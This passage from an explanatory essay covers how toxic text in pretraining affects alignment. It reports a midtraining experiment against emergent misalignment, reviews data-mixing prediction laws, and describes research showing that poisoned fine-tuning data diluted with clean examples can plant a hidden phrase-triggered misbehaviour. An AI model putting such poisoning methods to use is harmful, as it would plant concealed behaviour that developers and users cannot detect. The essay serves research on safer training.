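To test whether more documents would reduce misalignment further, the researchers trained nine models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of these documents. The smallest amount had little effect. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 26% on requests for advice and 19% on the broader tests. At 1.8 billion tokens it rose to 38% and 26%, still well below the rate without midtraining.

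The model at 300 million tokens repeated the main experiment with newly drawn documents, so it gives a rough idea of how much of this rise could be chance. Its rates differ from the original's by 5 and 2 points, while the rises from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens are 12 and 7 points. One repeat is a poor estimate of the noise, but this downturn is more convincing than the 4chan experiment's, because this experiment tested nine amounts and each rise is more than twice the difference between the repeat and the original.

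O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the cause may be negation neglect, models' tendency to learn poorly from statements that deny or restrict something. Every document contains an example of bad behaviour and a statement confining it to quarantine mode. If the model soon learns as much as it can from the restriction but keeps learning from the examples, a large enough dose will do more harm than good. They haven't tested this explanation, which has the same form as the calculation for the 4chan curve.

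The bad examples may not produce most of the benefit. The researchers also wrote documents in which quarantine mode made an AI steer every conversation towards baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. On requests for advice, these harmless versions reduced misalignment by an average of 9 points, compared with about 32 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. On the broader tests, they reduced it by an average of 13 points, roughly two-thirds of the 20-point reduction from the documents about unsafe behaviour.

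The method isn't ready for practical use. Telling the model that it was in "sandbox mode", without the special token, raised misalignment on requests for advice from 21% to 38%. The recipe that worked for the 120-billion-parameter model had little effect on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. A simpler technique, telling the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice, did better on requests for advice and about as well on the broader tests.

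### The clean text matters too

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that clean examples can do more than reduce the share of harmful ones. In several small fine-tuning experiments, a set of bad examples had little effect alone, but taught the model a hidden bad behaviour once the researchers added similar, clean examples.

Their explanation is that the model needs clean examples for contrast. If it sees only bad examples and all of them contain a particular phrase, the phrase carries no information, so the model has no reason to connect it with the behaviour. Adding clean examples without the phrase teaches the model to misbehave when the phrase appears. In one experiment, cutting the share of bad examples from 100% to 20% raised the rate of misaligned answers from 7% to 16% when the phrase was present but didn't change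 the rate when it was absent.

Maini and colleagues' harmfulness tag uses the same kind of contrast for a good purpose. It works as a warning because safe text never contains it.

Something similar could have happened in the 4chan experiment. The web text may have helped the models learn toxicity as a distinct way of writing, which an intervention could then suppress. This is speculation, since Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning on specially built datasets, and pretraining text is far messier. If so, the best share of toxic text would depend on the clean text as much as on the toxic text. At the same 10%, 4chan posts might have a different effect when mixed with informal but friendly forum posts than with C4's web pages, because hostility would be the main difference between the 4chan posts and the other forum posts.

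Clarke and colleagues warn, based on their results, that inspecting or filtering training data in isolation can miss problems. An auditor could train a model on a batch of documents alone and find nothing wrong, but the same batch could still cause harm in the full mixture.

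## Can the best share be predicted instead of searched for?

Researchers can train many small models on different pretraining mixtures and often predict from the results which mixture will give a large model the lowest loss. Developers can't yet calculate the best share of toxic text this way. The main prediction methods estimate loss or benchmark scores, whereas the inverted U concerns behaviour after post-training. These methods are also least precise at shares of a few per cent, where the 4chan curve falls fastest.

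### The cost of searching

The direct way to find the best share is to train a model at each candidate share and compare the results. Li, Chen and colleagues did this with twelve small models, using at most about 2,300 GPU-hours.

The same grid of twelve runs would cost far more for larger models, about $420,000 for models the size of those in *Alignment Pretraining* and about $33 million for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.

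Each additional kind of text multiplies the number of training runs. A developer who wanted to test six levels each of toxic posts, spam and dangerous science in every combination would need 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 runs, not counting repeats.

### Predicting from small runs

Prediction methods replace most of the large runs with proxy runs, which are small training runs on different mixtures. Researchers fit a formula to the results and use it to search through untested mixtures.

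Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, use one of the simplest formulas. For a fixed model size and amount of training, they predict the loss on one kind of text as

L = c + k · exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the shares of the sources. The constant c is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k is normally positive. A negative t means that more text from that source lowers the loss.

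They fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages, then used it to predict the losses for eight others. The average error was about 0.04 for code and less than 0.01 for books and web pages. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.88 for code, 0.13 for books and 0.10 for web pages.

To predict the results for a larger model, Ye and colleagues combine this formula with two others:

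1. Train small models of several sizes on each of 20 mixtures.
2. For each mixture and size, fit a curve of loss against training steps and extend it to the planned number of steps.
3. For each mixture, fit a curve of loss against model size and extend it to the planned size.
4. Fit the mixing formula to these predicted losses and find the mixture with the lowest one.

In one experiment, models with 70 million to 410 million weights were used to choose a data mixture for a model with a billion weights. The larger model trained on that mixture matched the performance of the default mixture in 27% fewer steps. But training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and by that estimate the small runs used about six times as much computing as the billion-weight run. The method saves computing only when the planned model is much larger than that.

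Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, use much smaller proxies and predict how mixtures rank instead of their exact losses. They trained 512 models, each with a million weights (not counting token embeddings), on random mixtures of 17 sources. They fitted a regression to the results, used it to score many untested mixtures, and averaged the 100 with the best scores. A regression built from decision trees almost perfectly predicted how 64 new mixtures would rank for models a thousand times larger, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Training all 512 proxies took about 2% of the computing needed to train one of the larger models.

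The low cost depends on an assumption that the order of the mixtures stays the same as models and training runs grow. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put size into the formula. If N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, their simpler version is

L = E + 1/(C₁r₁^γ₁ + C₂r₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

In this version, the mixture has its own term, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a second version, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale. The researchers fitted both versions to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion weights and tested them on models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The simpler version's average error ranged from 0.31% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia. The second version's worst error was 2.51%, on code. About ten mixtures were enough to fit the formulas for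 four sources, and about twenty were enough for six or eight.

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) compared these approaches on the 64 larger RegMix models. The average error on mixtures left out of the fit was 7.0% for the exponential formula, 6.5% for RegMix, 2.2% for the simpler formula by Shukor and colleagues, and 1.5% for Dai and Zheng's own formula. The comparison puts RegMix at a disadvantage, because Liu, Zheng and colleagues designed it for ranking and fitted it to hundreds of runs.

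Dai and Zheng derive their formula from a theory of why sources interact. They assume that the model learns the same basic skills from every source, while the specialised skills from each source compete for the model's limited capacity. If competition were the only effect, the best training mixture would have the same proportions as the test data. But the model also needs enough examples of each skill, so sources that are harder to learn should make up a larger share of the training data than of the test data.

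Other recent work aims to reduce the compute that prediction needs or extend it to larger models. *FastMix* (2026) optimises the mixture by gradient descent and reports cutting the search from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports better benchmark scores than earlier methods on models with up to 55 billion weights, of which about 1.2 billion are active for each token.

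### A thousand small runs

Developers already use proxy runs to design real training mixtures. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes data experiments that each used about 60 proxy models, with roughly 0.5 billion weights and about 60 billion training tokens per model.

The open-source Marin project used many more proxies, as Held (2026) describes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. They removed duplicates and benchmark answers, then sorted the documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. Next, they ran just over 1,000 small training experiments that sampled the buckets at different rates. They fitted a regression to the results to estimate benchmark performance from the sampling rates, and used it to guide the final mixture.

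Held writes that relatively low-quality documents can still be useful, because much of what a model encounters in use will be messy. Marin therefore uses the small runs to help decide how often to sample each quality band. A developer could likewise sort documents into toxicity bands and learn a sampling rate for each.

A thousand runs are still few for 200 buckets. The shares must add up to 100%, so 199 of them can vary freely. A regression with a curved effect for each of these shares and an interaction between every pair would have 20,100 coefficients to estimate. Researchers have to assume that most of these are zero or use a method that picks up only the strongest effects, and they could easily miss a simple peak in the effect of one small bucket.

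### Formulas that can't have a peak

Some formulas can't produce an inverted U whatever the data look like. Suppose there are only two sources, with toxic text at share p and clean text at 1 − p. The exponential formula becomes

L(p) = c + k · exp(t₁p + t₂(1 − p)) = c + k·e^(t₂) · e^((t₁ − t₂)p).

The slope of the predicted loss is k·e^(t₂)·(t₁ − t₂)·e^((t₁ − t₂)p). Exponentials are always positive, so the slope has the same sign at every p, and the predicted loss can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat. The linear version of RegMix has the same limitation because it gives a straight line when there are two sources.

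Ye and colleagues knew that a useful formula had to allow for a best mixture between the extremes. They get one by predicting the loss on each kind of test text separately and adding the results, weighted by how much of the test each kind makes up. With two kinds of test text, one loss can fall as p grows while the other rises:

L(p) = s₁(c₁ + k₁e^(−ap)) + s₂(c₂ + k₂e^(bp)).

Setting the slope to zero gives the lowest point,

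p* = ln(s₁k₁a / s₂k₂b) / (a + b),

which lies above zero whenever s₁k₁a is greater than s₂k₂b.

In an invented example, a test set is 10% forum posts and 90% web pages. If p is the share of forum posts in training, the loss is 3 + e^(−10p) on forum posts and 2.5 + 0.1e^(2p) on web pages.

| Share of forum posts in training | Loss on forum posts | Loss on web pages | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
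| 0% | 4.000 | 2.600 | 2.740 |
| 5% | 3.607 | 2.611 | 2.710 |
| 10% | 3.368 | 2.622 | 2.697 |
| 14.3% | 3.239 | 2.633 | 2.694 |
| 25% | 3.082 | 2.665 | 2.707 |
| 50% | 3.007 | 2.772 | 2.795 |

The loss on forum posts falls steadily down the table while the loss on web pages rises, and their weighted sum is lowest at a training share of 14.3%. This best share depends heavily on the makeup of the test set, which should reflect how much each kind of text matters. If forum posts made up 5% of the test, the best training share would be 8.1%, and if they made up 2%, it would be close to zero.

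The earlier calculation of remaining toxicity has the same form. If base toxicity grows exponentially with p and the fraction removed approaches a ceiling, remaining toxicity is the sum of a rising exponential and one that normally falls.

A formula's form can also produce a peak that the data don't support. In the formula by Shukor and colleagues, the term for toxic text is C₁p^γ₁. If C₁ is positive and γ₁ is below 1, the slope of this term is infinite at p = 0, so the formula always predicts that a little toxic text lowers the loss. If γ₁ is above 1, it predicts that a little toxic text raises the loss, provided that clean text helps at all. The prediction for small amounts of toxic text therefore depends on a single exponent, which researchers can estimate well only from runs with very low toxic shares. But Shukor and colleagues fitted their formula to runs in which every source made up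 at least 10% of the mixture, and Ye and colleagues' two-source mixtures contained between 25% and 75% code.

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traced the inconsistent results of several mixing methods to a similar mismatch. Each method assumes a particular relationship between the shares and the loss, but sets the parameters of that relationship inaccurately.

### Trying prediction on the 4chan scores

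The published 4chan results allow a rough test. Li, Chen and colleagues give toxicity scores after DPO at five shares of 4chan data. The exponential formula passes exactly through the scores at 0%, 5% and 10% when fitted to only those three, but its predictions for higher shares are far too low.

| | RealToxicityPrompts, predicted | RealToxicityPrompts, measured | ToxiGen, predicted | ToxiGen, measured |
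|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% 4chan text | 8.3 | 13.19 | 19.0 | 26.88 |
| 20% 4chan text | 5.0 | 15.97 | 8.0 | 29.34 |

Fitting a parabola, which can turn upwards, barely helps. At 20%, it predicts 8.3 on RealToxicityPrompts and 10.0 on ToxiGen. The scores up to 10% show little sign of the turn, so no curve fitted to them can reliably predict it.

Predicting the score at a share between tested ones works much better. A cubic curve through the scores at 0%, 5%, 15% and 20% predicts 14.4 on RealToxicityPrompts at 10%, where the measured score was 13.02. On ToxiGen it predicts 29.2, against a measured 27.45. These errors of 1.4 and 1.7 points are small compared with the drop from the clean model's score. But toxicity rises by only 2.5 to 3 points between the share with the lowest score and 20%, so errors of this size could hide or exaggerate the downturn in controllability.

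The sum of two exponentials has five adjustable numbers once its constants are merged. Only five DPO scores are published for each dataset, so fitting the formula would use all of them and leave none to test it on. Researchers would need scores at more shares to tell whether the formula is accurate or fits only because it is flexible.

### What changes with scale

Developers would have to predict the best share for a large model from small ones, and there is evidence that the best share can differ between them. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the ranking of mixtures changed with model size and training length, so they don't simply copy the best mixture from a small model. In experiments on models trained on both text and images, Shukor and colleagues' second formula predicted that larger models would do best with more plain text.

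The review *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts RegMix, where the rankings of mixtures were stable across the scales tested, with AutoScale, which predicts how the best mixture changes with the number of training tokens. The review concludes that neither approach guarantees results beyond the models and data sampled.

Repetition is one reason small experiments mislead. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed ordinary web text with about 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles and varied the proportions in steps of five percentage points. The loss on Wikipedia text was usually U-shaped across these proportions. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, the best share of web text in a run with a sixteenth of the planned tokens was 85 percentage points away from the best share in the full run. The short run repeated the Wikipedia articles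 far less often, so a high share of them looked better than it would in the full run.

If training uses T tokens and a share h comes from a source with n tokens, the model sees that source Th/n times. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut n by the same factor as T, which keeps the number of repetitions unchanged. With this correction, the same short run missed the best share by only 10 points. But for a model with 30 million weights, the correction increased the error from 25 points to 55.

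Repetition would matter for 4chan text too. Ten per cent of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion training tokens is 593 billion, and the 134.5 million posts in the 4chan archive would have to average about 4,400 tokens each to supply that many without repetition. A developer would need to repeat the archive many times or find other toxic text, and either might change the best share. Even with matched repetition, a prediction with an error of 10 points couldn't distinguish a best share of 10% from zero.

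Small models may also fail to learn some things at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. Models with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and began to improve only above 30%. Longer training barely helped; at a 20% share, a model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

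Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as having limited capacity, which it uses where that reduces the loss most. Below a certain share, using capacity to learn biographies reduces the loss less than using it for web text. This threshold falls as models grow. In their experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was roughly proportional to 1/M^1.15, where M is the number of weights, so a model ten times larger needed about a fourteenth of the frequency. If the same relationship held down to a model with a million weights, its threshold would be almost 3,000 times that of a model with a billion. A proxy that small could show no effect from a share that has a large effect on the larger model.

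The number of different facts mattered as well as the share. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies at random, a model with 410 million weights went from recalling almost nothing to recalling 37% of the details in the full set, because it saw each remaining biography more often. Similarly, 5% toxic text drawn from a small set of repeated posts might have a different effect from 5% drawn from a large and varied set, but a formula whose only input is p would give the same prediction for both.

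Toxicity probably doesn't have such a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to blur in varied text, where different facts have different thresholds. A model can also learn common insults without memorising individual posts. The 4chan scores show no obvious jump, though no model had a 4chan share between 0% and 5%.

### Predicting behaviour after post-training

Most of these methods predict loss on ordinary text, which would have led to the wrong choice in the 4chan experiment. The clean base model had a slightly lower loss than the 10% model, so minimising loss would have meant choosing the clean model, which was much more toxic after DPO. Predicting benchmark scores, as Marin does, wouldn't have helped either, because the scores barely changed with the share of 4chan data.

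Researchers can instead post-train every proxy and fit the formula to the toxicity measured afterwards. Post-training adds little computation compared with pretraining. Researchers can also apply several interventions to each base model and fit a separate curve for each intervention. They would need separate curves anyway, because steering and DPO can have different best shares.

It is less clear whether very small proxies would be informative. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that tiny proxies tend to become inaccurate for harder targets, such as mathematics and code, because they haven't had enough training. Responding to an instruction or to preference training is probably a similarly hard target. A model with a million weights might respond to DPO equally badly at every share, so its curve would be flat even if a larger model's curve had a clear peak.

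Toxicity scores are also noisier than loss, because they depend on a few thousand generated passages and an imperfect classifier, while loss is averaged over a very large number of tokens. RegMix worked partly because loss could be measured precisely in each of its 512 runs. A grid of safety-trained proxy models would need more repeats at each share to give an equally reliable curve.

Researchers could simplify the prediction by fitting one curve to the base model's toxicity and another to the fraction that remains after treatment, then multiplying the two. In the 4chan experiment, base toxicity rose with the share of 4chan data, and the fraction remaining after DPO seems to have fallen and then levelled off. Each could therefore follow a single exponential, which takes fewer runs to fit than a curve with a turning point.

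### An affordable test

A modest experiment could test whether the best share for controllability can be predicted. The plan below uses 20 billion tokens per run and models up to the size of those in the 4chan experiment. It assumes that a full-size run takes at most 192 GPU-hours, as in that experiment, and that training time is proportional to model size.

| Models | Shares of toxic text | Seeds per share | GPU-hours |
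|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter size | 0%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 25% for fitting; 6% and 12% held out | 3 | 1,300 |
| Half size | The same nine shares | 3 | 2,600 |
| Full size | 0%, the predicted best share, half of that share, and 25% | 3 | 2,300 |
| Controls at quarter and half size | 0%, with only 15 billion tokens | 3 | 320 |

The total is about 6,500 GPU-hours, less than three times the compute used for the original sweep. At this scale, training full-size models at all nine shares would take slightly less compute. The extra compute would test the prediction method, which would be useful for models that take too much compute to train more than once or twice.

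The shares are closest together near zero for two reasons. Toxicity after DPO fell quickly as the share rose from 0% to 10%, and the original experiment tested only one share between those two. A developer loosening a filter is also more likely to choose between 1% and 4% than between 16% and 25%.

Every run uses the same total number of tokens because developers usually plan training around a fixed budget. This also avoids the unequal training lengths of the original experiment, but toxic text then displaces clean text. At 25% toxic text, a model trains on 15 billion clean tokens. The controls train on the same amount of clean text and no toxic text, which shows how much of any change comes from having less clean text.

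Researchers would also need to match how often each toxic post is repeated. If a planned large model would train on each post four times, the small models should use a set of toxic posts small enough that they also train on each one four times.

After pretraining, every model would go through the same DPO and steering, and the researchers would compare steered models at equal loss. They would fit their curves to seven shares at each size and predict the scores at 6% and 12% before looking at them. They would then record their prediction of the best share for the full-size model before training that model.

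The most useful measure of success is how much toxicity a wrong prediction would add. The DPO curves in the 4chan experiment were almost flat between 10% and 15%, so a prediction there could be off by five percentage points and add almost no toxicity. The same error near zero could add far more, since going from 5% to 0% raised the RealToxicityPrompts score by almost 10 points.

Researchers can choose some of the runs after seeing earlier results. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats proxy runs as a classical mixture experiment, the kind used for products whose ingredients must add up to 100%, so that researchers can choose the most informative mixtures instead of sampling at random. *Data Mixture Optimization* describes a method that picks the next mixture, model size and training length based on what is still uncertain after the earlier runs. Applied here, the method might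 stop testing shares above 16% once the upturn was clear and test more shares around the lowest point instead.

Testing two small sizes would show whether the best share changes as models grow, but not what rule the change follows. If the best share were 8% at quarter size and 12% at half size, it could be 16% at full size if each doubling added four points, or 18% if each doubling multiplied the share by 1.5. The full-size runs would help choose between these rules, but a developer planning a model a hundred times larger would still need to test at least one more size in between.
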